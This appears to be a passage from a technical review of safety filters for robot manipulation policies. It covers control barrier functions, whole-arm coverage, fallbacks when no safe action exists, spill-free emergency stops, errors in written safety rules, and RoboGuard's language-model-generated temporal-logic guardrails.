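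A barrier function for the forearm would slow the arm immediately. If h is the forearm's clearance and α is 2 per second, the forearm may descend at no more than 6 cm a second, which limits the gripper to 12 cm a second. The speed limit falls as the clearance shrinks, and the gripper can descend by no more than 6 cm in total. If the table is further down than that, the robot must move its elbow before it can put the cup there.

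### Five guarded ellipsoids

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended AEGIS to more of the arm. Its filter puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, three of them overlapping along the forearm. Each one adds a constraint to the filter's optimisation problem. A sixth ellipsoid represents the hazard. The software fits it at the start of the run, then shifts its centre using optical flow, which tracks points on the hazard from one camera image to the next.

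The policy commands only the hand, so the filter has to predict how the rest of the arm will follow. For ellipsoid k, it computes

v_k = J_k J_ee⁺ u

where u is the commanded motion of the hand. The matrix J_ee⁺ converts u into the smallest joint speeds that would produce it, and J_k converts those joint speeds into the motion of the ellipsoid. In the example with the wine glass, the whole product amounts to multiplying by one half.

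This prediction is only approximate. The hand's motion has six components, three for position and three for rotation, but the simulated arm, a Franka Panda, has seven joints, so it can swing its elbow without moving its hand. The low-level controller may therefore produce the commanded hand motion with different joint speeds from the ones the formula assumes. An unpredicted swing of the forearm has the same effect as the creeping base in the earlier example. If the swing carries the forearm towards the glass at 5 cm per second, with α at 10 per second as in these experiments, the forearm can pass its limit by up to 5 mm. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, so the filter does not limit how close they come to the hazard.

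#### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan built a benchmark in which the hazard stands still, circles, shuttles back and forth, or moves away by 50, 150 or 300 mm. Each of the six conditions has 624 runs. A run counts as a collision if the robot's activity shifts the hazard by more than 1 mm from where it should be.

Averaged over the six conditions, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% of runs to 27.27%. The robot completed its task without a collision in 50.43% of runs, up from 29.35%. Task completion regardless of collisions was 62.93% without the filter and 61.38% with it, a difference too small and uncertain to interpret. Many of the remaining collisions were slight or indirect. Runs with recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

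AEGIS had collisions in 35.74% of the same runs and safe completions in 44.90%. The difference in collisions was statistically significant, but the difference in safe completions was not.

The comparison also included OSCBF, a filter that corrects motor torques and models the robot as a set of spheres. It had collisions in 48.96% of runs, although it acts closer to the motors than the other two filters. Agarwal and Raghunathan caution against blaming the interface, since OSCBF's spheres don't reach the open fingertips. When they also gave it a larger shape for the hazard, its collision rate in the 300 mm condition fell from 31.73% to 25.80%, which was not significantly different from their own filter's 22.44%. A filter on motor commands can in principle stop any movement of the arm, but only if its model of the arm includes the part about to hit something.

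The physical test used an SO-101, a small desktop arm, for four placement tasks while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. If the runs were independent, a difference in contacts this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But they may not be independent, because they were four repetitions of four tasks, and a person moving a hazard by hand can't repeat the motion exactly. Three contacts in 16 runs are compatible with a true contact rate between about 4% and 46% with the filter.

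#### The separate effects of link coverage and tracking

On the original SafeLIBERO scenes, where the hazard stands still, the gripper's ellipsoid alone supplied about nine tenths of the reduction in collisions achieved with all five. The unfiltered policy had collisions in 83.44% of runs. Guarding the gripper alone reduced this to 31.31%, and adding the wrist and forearm reduced it to 25.19%. With exact information about the hazard, the extra ellipsoids cut collisions from 21.94% to 14.44%, so camera errors reduced their benefit.

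Safe completions rose only from 51.56% to 52.88% when the filter covered more of the arm, and the difference was not significant. Many runs that would have ended in a collision instead ended with the robot failing harmlessly at its task. These harmless failures made up 1.50% of runs without a filter and 21.94% with the five ellipsoids. The same happens in the wine glass example, where the filter protects the glass but the cup never reaches the table.

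Tracking helped only when the hazard moved. In the 300 mm condition, collisions occurred in 45.99% of runs without a filter, 30.29% with a filter that kept using the hazard's initial position, and 22.44% with a filter that tracked it. The two filters used different text prompts to find the hazard, so tracking may not explain the whole difference between them. In a separate series that kept the prompt the same, the collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% when the position was at most one second old, and rose to 29.97% when it was updated only every four seconds.

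The simulated results are weak evidence of how the filter would perform around people. All the moving hazards travelled at 5 cm a second, so they moved about 1.3 cm in the quarter of a second between the filter's updates. A person's hand moving at 1 metre a second would travel 25 cm in that time. The tracker also assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't turn much, which suits a bottle sliding across a table better than a hand reaching for it.

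Even when the software had the hazard's exact shape and motion, the collision rate was still 18.43%. Agarwal and Raghunathan did not measure the separate contributions of the unguarded elbow and upper arm, the approximate link motion, and the moments when the optimisation has no solution and the software sends the policy's own command.

### The whole arm and whatever it is holding

All five ellipsoids belong to the robot's own links, so a tall carton in the gripper can stick out beyond them. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) covers every moving link and, once the robot has grasped an object, treats that object as one more link. To do this, the software reconstructs the object's shape from camera images and works out how it sits in the hand.

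A comparison on SafeLIBERO tested several degrees of coverage with the same policy. A run counted as safe if the robot moved no object by more than 1 cm, except those it had to touch for the task.

| What the filter covers | Safe runs | Safe and task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.25% | 19.00% |
| AEGIS: hand, one obstacle | 70.87% | 51.06% |
| Hand, all obstacles | 82.75% | 46.25% |
| Hand and carried object, all obstacles | 68.40% | 46.96% |
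| Whole arm without carried object, all obstacles | 77.50% | 46.31% |
| Whole arm and carried object, all obstacles | 97.38% | 59.38% |

A filter that covered both the arm and the carried object worked much better than one that covered only one of them. A run is safe only if there are no collisions, so it is still unsafe if the filter keeps the forearm from hitting the milk carton but the orange juice in the gripper knocks the carton over.

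Surprisingly, the version that guards only the hand against all obstacles was safe in 82.75% of runs, more than the version that guards the whole arm but not the carried object. The manually designed ellipsoid around the hand is larger for tall items such as milk and orange juice, so it includes part of what the gripper carries. The versions that model the carried object separately fit the robot more closely. Some of the differences in the table therefore reflect how much padding the shapes add, as well as which parts they cover.

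Extending protection from the hand to the whole arm raised safe runs by 29 percentage points in Zhen and colleagues' experiment, whereas Agarwal and Raghunathan's extra ellipsoids reduced collisions by only 6. The experiments differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that Zhen and colleagues counted every object in the scene, which gave the forearm more to hit. The benefit of guarding the elbow depends on what is near it, so an engineer can't use an average over one set of tabletop scenes to predict the benefit in a narrow kitchen.

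#### The moment of grasping

The proof in *WBAG* holds before and after the grasp, but not during the switch between the two. When the robot closes its fingers on a carton, the shape it has to protect suddenly grows to include the carton. If the carton is already touching its neighbour, h jumps from positive to negative and the robot starts outside the new safe set.

Wilkinson and colleagues face the same problem, since anything the robot picks up starts out touching the surface under it. They rely on the barrier condition to bring the object gradually back into the safe set. Their guarantee also requires the object to stay fixed in the hand. They allow for a small shift by enclosing the object in a larger volume, but a carton that slips further can stick out of that volume.

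Both filters leave the fingers unconstrained. Zhen and colleagues pass the gripper command through unchanged and do not model finger movement, so neither their optimisation nor their proof rules out the robot letting go of a full cup.

#### Filtering joint commands

The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues corrects joint velocities, so it doesn't need to predict how the arm will follow the hand. It divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere between, so it can serve as a barrier function without a separate formula for each object. The filter applies this function to hundreds of points on the arm and the carried object. On the real robot, the software rebuilt the barrier function 40 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second.

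On SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 23.1% of runs. AEGIS raised this to 73.0%, the joint-level filter without the carried object to 76.7%, and the full filter to 91.2%, but AEGIS completed slightly more runs safely than the full filter, 54.4% against 52.1%. The full filter did worst on tasks that vary which object the robot must fetch, where it reduced task completion from 49.5% to 39.0%. Wilkinson and colleagues observed the policy leaving its intended path and then trying to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching.

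The filter also ran on a real Franka arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the arm's workspace. In the reported trial, the barrier function stayed positive and the robot completed two placements. This shows that the software is fast enough to run on the arm, but a single trial can't establish a failure rate. Avoiding a fast enough obstacle would also require the arm's joints to turn faster than they can.

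*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm by a different method, which also prevents the arm from hitting itself. Before each action, the software samples about a thousand joint positions from a region around the current one and tests each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It cuts away the parts of the region where it finds collisions until few collisions remain. If the policy's action could take the arm outside the remaining region, the software shortens the action but keeps its direction.

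With the settings used, the guarantee gives 99.5% confidence that no more than 2% of the permitted region is in collision. The robot picks one point in that region, so its collision risk is limited to 2% only if the policy is no more likely than a random draw to pick a point in collision. Beaudin and colleagues state this assumption and call it reasonable. For a chunk of ten actions, the confidence falls to 95%. By the paper's formula, these settings need about 2,100 samples, but the experiments used 1,024, so the theorem may not strictly cover the experiments.

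The measured results are better than that bound. A simulated arm picking a can out of a cluttered bin was in collision in 31.3% of time steps without the filter and 0.04% with it, but task success fell from 73.3% to 66.4%. On a real arm with an obstacle in its way, the unfiltered policy collided in all 25 runs and the filtered policy in none, though with so few runs the true rate could still be about 11%. Successful filtered runs were also slower, averaging 97 seconds compared with 54 without the filter. The method assumes that the surroundings stay almost still, and Beaudin and colleagues say that handling people and spilled liquid would require further work.

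#### Coverage compared

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* guards only the hand, like AEGIS, but it updates its obstacles at every step. To find the object the robot is heading for, it uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image most influence the next action. It then treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, the robot collided in 27% of runs with this filter, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, and in 71% with a filter that used only the obstacle's initial position. With still obstacles, the figures were 27% for this filter and 21% for the simpler one, though the simpler one had the advantage of the simulator's own labels for the obstacle.

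| Filter | Parts it guards | What it avoids | Command it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Hand | One object, located at the start | Hand motion |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | Hand | All tracked objects except the current target, updated at every step | Hand motion |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist, forearm | One object, tracked as it moves | Hand motion |
| Zhen and colleagues | All moving links, carried object | All objects the task doesn't involve, located at the start | Hand motion |
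| Wilkinson and colleagues | All links, carried object | All space that the sensors report as occupied, updated continuously | Joint velocities |
| Beaudin and colleagues | All links, also against each other | Objects in a simulated copy of the scene | Joint positions |

In all four papers that tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, it avoided collisions in 69% to 73% of runs, although the papers counted collisions differently. Most of the other filters have had only one set of tests, run by the people who built them.

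*Your Model Already Knows* reports occasional collisions of the elbow and upper arm, and explains that adding more ellipsoids would not fully solve the problem because the filter controls only the hand's position and orientation and leaves the joints to another controller. To protect the whole arm faithfully, engineers have to model that controller or move the filter below it. Agarwal and Raghunathan used a rough model of the controller, while Wilkinson and colleagues moved the filter below it.

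### Coverage that lapses by design

Some filters are active during only part of a task. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, built one to help robots recover from failed grasps. When a robot has failed repeatedly at the same spot, the software marks a zone there, and a barrier function steers the hand around it on the next approach. The software switches the filter off while the robot is grasping and transporting an object, because the filter could interfere with contact. It also deletes the zones when the hand gets close to its true target.

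This is sensible for its purpose. The zones mark places where the robot failed, not where it could hurt someone, and Zhang and colleagues measured only task success, which rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. But the same schedule would suit a safety rule poorly. If a robot took three seconds to reach the cup, one to grasp it and six to carry it across the table, the filter would be off for seven of the ten seconds, including whenever water could spill on the laptop. Describing the product as "filtered by a control barrier function" would be true but would not reveal this.

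Any filter for manipulation needs an exception that allows some contact, because a robot has to touch an object to pick it up. A narrower exception covers particular objects instead of whole phases. Zhen and colleagues exempt the target, the destination and whatever supports them, and keep every other constraint active throughout. Wilkinson and colleagues clear two boxes from the map of occupied space, one around the target and one around the destination. Anything else inside those boxes, such as the fingers of someone reaching for the same bowl, could disappear from the map too.

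The exception depends on identifying the target correctly. If the software mistakes the wine glass for the cup, it removes the protection from the object the arm is about to hit. *Your Model Already Knows* limits this risk by exempting an object only when it receives clearly more of the policy's attention than any other. If no object does, they all remain obstacles. In most simulated tests of the other filters, the researchers supplied the identities of the targets or obstacles, so those results do not include such mistakes.

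### Commands that bypass the check

Even a filter that covers every link can't stop a command that reaches the motors without passing through it. A robot usually runs many programs at once, and several may be able to start a movement, such as the policy, a navigation system, a calibration routine or a remote-control interface. A filter attached to the policy's output has no effect on commands from the other programs.

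Computer-security researchers worked out the corresponding requirement in the 1970s. A reference monitor is a component that enforces a policy on every access, and complete mediation is the requirement that no access bypass it. According to *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026), any positive guarantee of safety for a physical agent depends on complete mediation. Every action that could have a protected effect must pass through a single trusted point, which must fail closed, meaning that a fault in it blocks actions.

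The filter's log doesn't record commands that bypass the filter, so a test that examines only this log will miss any harmful movements they cause. These movements belong to P(I) in the earlier sum of failure probabilities, and estimating P(I) requires measurements at the motors or in the room.

*ROSClaw* (2026) connects a language-model agent to robots that run ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. A speed limit on the main movement command would leave other routes open, so the checker also blocks every interface that is not on an approved list. In the experiments, the agent could not change the robot's settings. A separate emergency stop halts the robot regardless of what the agent does. Approved functions still need their own safe limits. A navigation program, for example, chooses its own speeds after the agent calls it.

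Such a list constrains the agent, but it doesn't prove that no other program can move the robot. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) assumes that the system is installed so that there are no alternative routes, the checker is protected against tampering, and only the checker controls the ability to act. Whoever installs the robot has to establish that these assumptions hold for that particular machine, and check them again when someone adds a program or replaces a controller.

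Mediation also has a physical limit in robots that it doesn't have in computer security. An operating system can keep a file closed by denying the request to open it, but a robot's gate can't always keep a cup from falling by blocking the command to open the gripper. A wet cup can slide out of closed fingers without any command passing through the gate.

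## What happens when no safe action is left?

When a filter rejects a command, the robot still has to do something, and its options depend on where its earlier commands have taken it. Those commands can leave it with no safe option even if each one obeyed the rule. In the braking example, the gripper was 20 cm from the person and still outside its 10 cm limit, but at 1 metre a second it could no longer stop in time, so every possible command would break the rule. In a milder trap, the robot can stay safe indefinitely but never finish its task.

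### Permitted dead ends

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, use the term *safe dead end* for an action that passes the check on the next step but leaves the policy no chance of completing its task safely. An *unsafe shortcut* breaks the rule straight away. Their worked example has four actions, which could be four ways of carrying the cup past the laptop:

```
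Cup beside the laptop
|
|-- over the laptop    (policy picks it 16 times in 27)
|      breaks the rule at once
|
|-- into the corner    (8 in 27)
|      keeps the rule, then never gets out
|
|-- round the front    (2 in 27)
|      keeps the rule, delivers the cup 1 time in 4
|
|-- round the back     (1 in 27)
       keeps the rule, always delivers the cup
```

A one-step check removes the first branch and allows the other three. If those three keep their relative odds, the arm enters the corner 73% of the time and delivers the cup in only 14% of attempts. If a program also multiplied each action's probability by the chance of a safe delivery afterwards, the arm would never enter the corner. It would go round the back two times in three and deliver the cup in 75% of attempts.

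No adjustment to the one-step check can achieve this. Suppose two gaps have the same clearance and the same probability under the policy. The left gap is blocked further on in half of all rooms, and the right gap is blocked in the other half. A program that uses only the clearance and the probability has to treat every room alike, so on average it succeeds in half of them. To do better, it needs information about what lies beyond the next step.

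A dead end of this kind depends on the policy. Another controller might back out of the corner, but no controller could have stopped the fast-moving gripper in time.

### Choosing actions by the futures they leave open

In principle, a program could estimate what each action would lead to by simulating what the policy would do next. Nguyen and colleagues derive how many simulations are enough. By their formula, picking the best of the four actions above with 95% confidence takes up to about 1,600 simulations of each, which is far too many for a robot in mid-movement.

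Their practical method, VICS-G, uses a cheap substitute:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A gate looks for signs of trouble. It reacts if the action repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, if it would end the task prematurely, or if an explicit ban covers it. Otherwise the robot executes the action.
3. If the gate reacts, the program collects the policy's 12 likeliest actions and discards any that are too improbable or fail basic checks.
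4. It scores the rest by their probability, their immediate risk and a "future" term, and picks the highest. If none survives, the robot executes the policy's original action.

The future term is a hand-written formula. It gives turns a small bonus and subtracts points for actions that the robot has recently repeated.

The tests used simulated household robots and tested each of three kinds of task with a standard policy and a safety-trained one. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the average safety cost, which is the simulator's penalty for unsafe events. The local check is modelled on SafeDec and considers only immediate risk.

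| Task and policy | Policy alone | Local check | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89.4 / 1.66 | 77.5 / 0.93 | 89.4 / 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5 / 0.40 | 85.0 / 0.26 | 93.1 / 0.34 |
| Find object, standard | 78.0 / 7.97 | 67.5 / 0.93 | 75.5 / 3.39 |
| Find object, safety-trained | 85.0 / 1.12 | 81.5 / 0.26 | 85.0 / 0.86 |
| Fetch, standard | 48.8 / 15.05 | 30.8 / 2.97 | 51.2 / 10.78 |
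| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0 / 3.47 | 36.6 / 1.74 | 55.8 / 3.01 |

VICS-G cut the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task completion never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. The local check cut the safety cost further in every setting but completed far fewer tasks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that its runs also ended sooner, which left less time for accidents, but this explains only part of the difference. The local check also had a lower safety cost per step than VICS-G in all six settings, so someone who cared only about breakages would still choose it.

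It is also doubtful that the future term caused the improvement. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only this term, the differences in cost and violations were too uncertain to show that it helped. On the object-finding task with the standard policy, the term lowered completion by 3 points. The immediate-risk score already penalises a failed retry heavily, so the future term may have added little.

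A more basic limit is that the gate reacts mainly to trouble that has already happened. When the arm first turns into the corner, nothing has gone wrong yet, so the gate accepts the move and the program never compares it with the routes round the laptop. VICS-G can help a robot out of a loop of failed attempts, but it may do nothing to keep the robot from entering the dead end. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their error bound does not cover steps where the gate accepts the policy's own action.

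A variant called VICS-R does look ahead, but only once per run, within the first 16 steps. It simulates four continuations for each of up to three actions. With VICS-R, the robot completed 52 of 172 fetching tasks without any safety cost, compared with 48 with VICS-G. This gain required a specially modified simulator.

### Getting past the obstacle

A filter that always picks the nearest safe command can itself get the robot stuck. When the filter stops the arm at the laptop's edge, the policy receives almost the same image as before and repeats its command, such as to move straight ahead at 25 cm a second.

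*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* changes what counts as the best safe command. The software adds up the movements in the policy's action chunk to predict the hand's path. If the path enters the obstacle's region, it draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with a point for entering the detour, one for leaving it and one for rejoining the original path. It picks the better route by clearance, progress, length and distance from the policy's path. The filter then minimises

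|u − u_policy|² + λ|u − u_route|²

while the barrier condition stays in force. If λ is 1 and the route calls for 20 cm a second sideways, the best command without an obstacle would be the average of the two, 12.5 cm a second forward and 10 sideways. The barrier removes the forward part, so the arm slides sideways at 10 cm a second instead of standing still.

On SafeLIBERO, the share of runs that finished the task without a collision rose from 47.2% with AEGIS (151 of 320) to 49.7% with the new method (159 of 320), a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The share rose from 41.3% to 55.0% on one group of tasks but fell from 73.8% to 67.5% on another. The method considers only two ways around an obstacle, so it has no alternative if both are blocked.

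### When the filter's problem has no solution

Two rules can each be reasonable and still contradict each other. Suppose the gripper must stay 10 cm from a person's hand and 5 cm from a wine glass. The hand is 12 cm away on the left and approaching at 20 cm a second, and the glass is 8 cm away on the right. With α at 2 per second, the rule for the hand requires the gripper to move right at 16 cm a second or faster, but the rule for the glass limits it to 6 cm a second. No speed satisfies both, so the optimisation has no solution and the software needs a fallback.

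The table shows the result of each of five fallbacks in this example, assuming that the arm reaches any commanded speed instantly and that the policy was moving it toward the hand at 25 cm per second.

| Fallback | What the arm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own command | Keeps moving towards the hand | Touches the hand after 0.27 seconds |
| Stop | Stands still | The hand reaches it after 0.6 seconds |
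| Relax the rule for the glass | Retreats at 16 to 18 cm a second | Stays 10 cm from the hand, hits the glass after almost half a second |
| Prepared backup | Lifts at 50 cm a second | Stays at least 11 cm from the hand |
| Human takeover | Stands still until someone takes control | Same as stopping, unless that person acts within 0.6 seconds |

The multi-link filter by Agarwal and Raghunathan uses the first option and logs the command. This keeps the robot moving and leaves a useful record, but it removes the protection when the rules are hardest to satisfy. Agarwal and Raghunathan say that the filter has no certified fallback and list safe fallbacks as future work.

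*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, relaxes the rules instead. The planner can violate each constraint slightly in exchange for a large penalty, so the problem always has a solution, and any non-zero relaxation shows that the robot could not meet the original rules. If the solver still fails to finish, the robot keeps its previous plan, which satisfied the constraints when the planner made it but may now be out of date. Relaxation also requires someone to decide which rule to relax first. In the example, the penalty should be much larger for approaching the hand than for approaching the glass.

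#### Does the choice make a difference?

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) compared two fallbacks on a simulated humanoid walking over uneven ground. One made the motors resist all movement until the filter had a solution again. The other reverted to the walking policy with its motor forces capped. Over 200 matched trials, the robot stayed up for about 10 to 11 seconds with either fallback, and the difference was not significant.

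The choice of fallback may still matter. The filter's problem was unsolvable only about 5% to 11% of the time, so most of the walking was the same under both fallbacks. When no solution is left, a humanoid may also be falling already, and then neither fallback can save it. The experiment measured how long the robot lasted, which is little evidence of how safe anyone standing next to it would be. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking the constraints so that the filter drops less critical ones before position and collision limits.

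#### Keeping a way out

The lift in the table works, but the filter could not have found it. At the instant the two rules clash, moving straight up changes neither distance, so it helps satisfy neither inequality. Its benefit appears only when a program simulates the movement for a few tenths of a second.

A *backup control barrier function* does this in advance. Like the braking-distance barrier, it relies on a simulated manoeuvre, but the manoeuvre must also end in a state where the robot can remain safely, such as standing still in clear space. At every step, the filter permits only commands that keep the manoeuvre available. If the optimisation later has no solution, the robot switches to the manoeuvre. *FastBridge* (2026), a paper on fast drone flight, lists three conditions for this to be sound: the manoeuvre must stay within the motors' limits, its commands must vary smoothly with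 the robot's state, and it must reach the safe end states.

The simulation also has to model the robot and its surroundings accurately. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a simulated drone whose physical constants were uncertain. An ordinary backup filter let the drone leave the safe set, while a version that allowed for the uncertainty kept it inside. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim and colleagues consider a loose ceiling light above an apparently clear floor. A filter that tests its backup against the room as it is now may let the robot drive to a spot where it can no longer brake before the light falls in front of it. In simulations of falling and toppling objects, a four-legged robot stayed safe in 43.3% of runs with such a filter, and in 99.3% when the filter tested the same backup against the objects' predicted positions. The method assumes that the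 robot itself doesn't set the objects moving, so its guarantee doesn't cover a robot that knocks over a stack of boxes.

Human takeover also needs a backup. A filter that runs 20 times a second completes 20 cycles in the second a person takes to react. The robot has to reach a state in which it can wait before a call for help is useful.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping is often safe for an empty arm bolted to a table, but it can be dangerous when the arm is carrying liquid. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops on a real arm carrying an open container, 8 cm across, that held water 6 cm deep. A fast stop took 0.72 seconds, tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees and raised the water at the container's wall by about 2 cm. A stop that allowed for the liquid's motion took 0.99 seconds, tilted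 the surface by 5.0 degrees and raised the water by about 3.5 mm. If the arm is carrying a full cup of hot coffee, a fast stop meant to protect someone in front of it can scald them.

The gentle stop needs more room. The arm was moving at about 49 cm a second, so if it slowed evenly, it would travel about 18 cm in the fast stop and 24 cm in the gentle one. The conflict doesn't always arise. At another point in the same movement, the gentle stop took 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.70 for the fast one, and still tilted the water less.

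The gentle stop also depends on a model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately set one constant 50% too high, the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees, above the 5-degree limit. Their method assumes the arm is free to move in any direction while it stops, which may not be true next to a person. It also doesn't yet suit containers with complicated shapes, such as many mugs.

A two-legged robot falls over if its power is cut. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the power cut with a controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. This controller works from some postures and fails from others. They test it by starting a simulator from states recorded on the real robot, running the stop, and noting whether the robot falls or hits something. A neural network learns to predict the result, and the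 robot stops early when the predicted chance of a safe stop gets too low. Sun and colleagues restrict the method to a known task and environment, so a robot carrying an unfamiliar load may be much less likely to stop safely than the network predicts.

A robot can stop correctly when interrupted and still leave a hazard behind. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a new request while holding a hot drink. Cancelling the old task in software leaves the drink in the gripper, so the robot should first put it down somewhere safe. The same problem arises if the robot has just put a pan of oil on the stove. Moving to a supposedly safer place can also cause harm. In 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

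### Valid rules that the robot can no longer keep

Tsai and colleagues distinguish two properties that a protection can lose. *Protection validity* means the active constraints still express the safety requirement, given the current situation and earlier events. *Protection viability* means the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those constraints.

The water experiment shows how validity and viability can fail separately. Suppose the arm is moving at 49 cm a second, has 20 cm in which to stop, and its software lists the cup as empty. The fast stop needs 18 cm, so the robot can keep its rule. The protection is viable but not valid, because the rule doesn't cover the water. Then a camera image shows that the cup is full, and the software adds a limit on tilting the surface. The rule is now valid, but the robot can't keep it, because the gentle stop needs 24 cm and only 20 cm remain.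 If the image had arrived 5 cm earlier, the robot could have kept its distance without spilling the water. Tsai and colleagues would have it put avoiding the person first and limiting the spill second.

Correcting a rule can therefore reveal that the robot already has no safe action left. Engineers also can't deal with perception first and fallbacks later, because a fallback that suits an empty cup may be wrong for a full one. Tsai and colleagues have not built a robot that tracks both properties.

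*Safe non-completion* means that a robot fails its task but ends in a stable state without harming anyone. Most benchmarks can't confirm this. For example, the harmless failures that Agarwal and Raghunathan counted could include both an arm that has put its object down and one that is still holding it in mid-air when time runs out. In a kitchen, someone would have to take the cup out of that second arm's gripper. Tsai and colleagues propose recording whether a safe recovery remained possible throughout a run, and counting any human intervention as a rescue rather than as harm the robot prevented.

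## How can a written rule miss the hazard it was meant to prevent?

A robot can obey its rules and still do harm, even with accurate sensors, a filter that covers its whole arm and plenty of room to stop. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm never touches the pitcher, but moving the lamp drags the pitcher off the table.

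An example with invented distances shows how little a clearance rule helps here. Suppose the arm must stay at least 10 cm from the pitcher. It grasps the lamp 40 cm from the pitcher and carries it directly away. The cord has 15 cm of slack, so it goes tight when the arm is 55 cm from the pitcher, and after that the lamp pulls the pitcher along. The arm was always at least 30 cm outside its limit, and that margin had grown to 45 cm by the time the pitcher began to move.

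Tsai and colleagues call it a grounding failure when the robot's software doesn't represent the cord. If the software represents the cord and the robot pulls anyway, the fault lies in predicting the effect, forming a suitable constraint or enforcing it. A better camera would not be enough, because the clearance rule has no term for the cord.

### Six ways to get a rule wrong

Leaving out a hazard is one of several errors that a rule's author can make.

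| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The rules cover the arm's distance from the pitcher but not the cord | The lamp drags the pitcher off the table |
| Poor proxy | The software marks a cloth "cleaned" when the rinsing step ends | The robot wipes a chair with paint still in the cloth |
| Wrong formalisation | Someone writes "not always on the epoxy floor" for "never on the epoxy floor" | The robot may cross the floor every day |
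| Conflict | "Stop when anyone is within a metre" and "never stand in the fire exit" | During an evacuation, a robot in the exit can't obey both |
| Excessive restriction | "Never pick up anything sharp" | The robot leaves scissors lying where it is about to work |
| Hazard the language can't express | "Turn the stove off before the oil overheats", in a logic without clocks or temperatures | The nearest formula, "eventually off", allows the stove to burn for an hour |

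In another thought experiment by Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it rinses the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair, and the paint doesn't show on the folded cloth. They argue that a finished step in a plan doesn't prove the physical change took place. The restriction on the cloth should stay until the robot has evidence about that particular cloth.

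The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) includes an example robot that has to avoid an epoxy floor. The formula for this rule appears to be ¬G epoxy, where ¬ means "not" and G means "always". A robot satisfies that formula if it is off the epoxy at least once, even if it is on the epoxy the rest of the time. The rule should be G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to always be off the epoxy.

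An overly strict rule can itself be dangerous. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a real robot to put a roll of tape on a shelf. Their planner made the task safer by having the robot first move a nearby pair of scissors into a pot. A ban on handling sharp objects would have prevented that step.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the plans of simulated household robots against temporal-logic rules. These rules cover forbidden states, such as liquid near electronics, and the order of events, such as turning the stove off at some point after turning it on. Zhan and colleagues say they left out rules about heat exposure, deforming objects and exact timing because their simulators can't model these well enough to check them. A logic with clocks could state a ten-minute limit for the stove, but testing it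 would still require a simulator that keeps realistic time.

### RoboGuard: a language model writes the rules

Writing formulas by hand for every building is slow, and the right formulas change when someone moves a ladder. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a language model to write the formulas instead. Its system, RoboGuard, checks the plans that a second language model makes for a wheeled robot.

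1. A designer writes a few general rules in English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. A language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's commands, and a map of the regions and objects that the robot has found so far. It reasons step by step and writes LTL formulas for this particular place, such as G(!goto(region_1)), where ! means "not". It never receives the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence the formulas directly.
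3. A program converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the plan through it. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. If not, the program substitutes behaviour that does satisfy them.

Unlike CORE's rules, which mark regions on a floor map, RoboGuard's apply to commands in a plan.

According to RoboGuard's theorem, the third step always returns a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposed. If the language model leaves out a necessary formula in the second step, the plan can be dangerous even though the theorem still holds. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the generated formulas match the designer's understanding of what is safe.

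#### What the tests found

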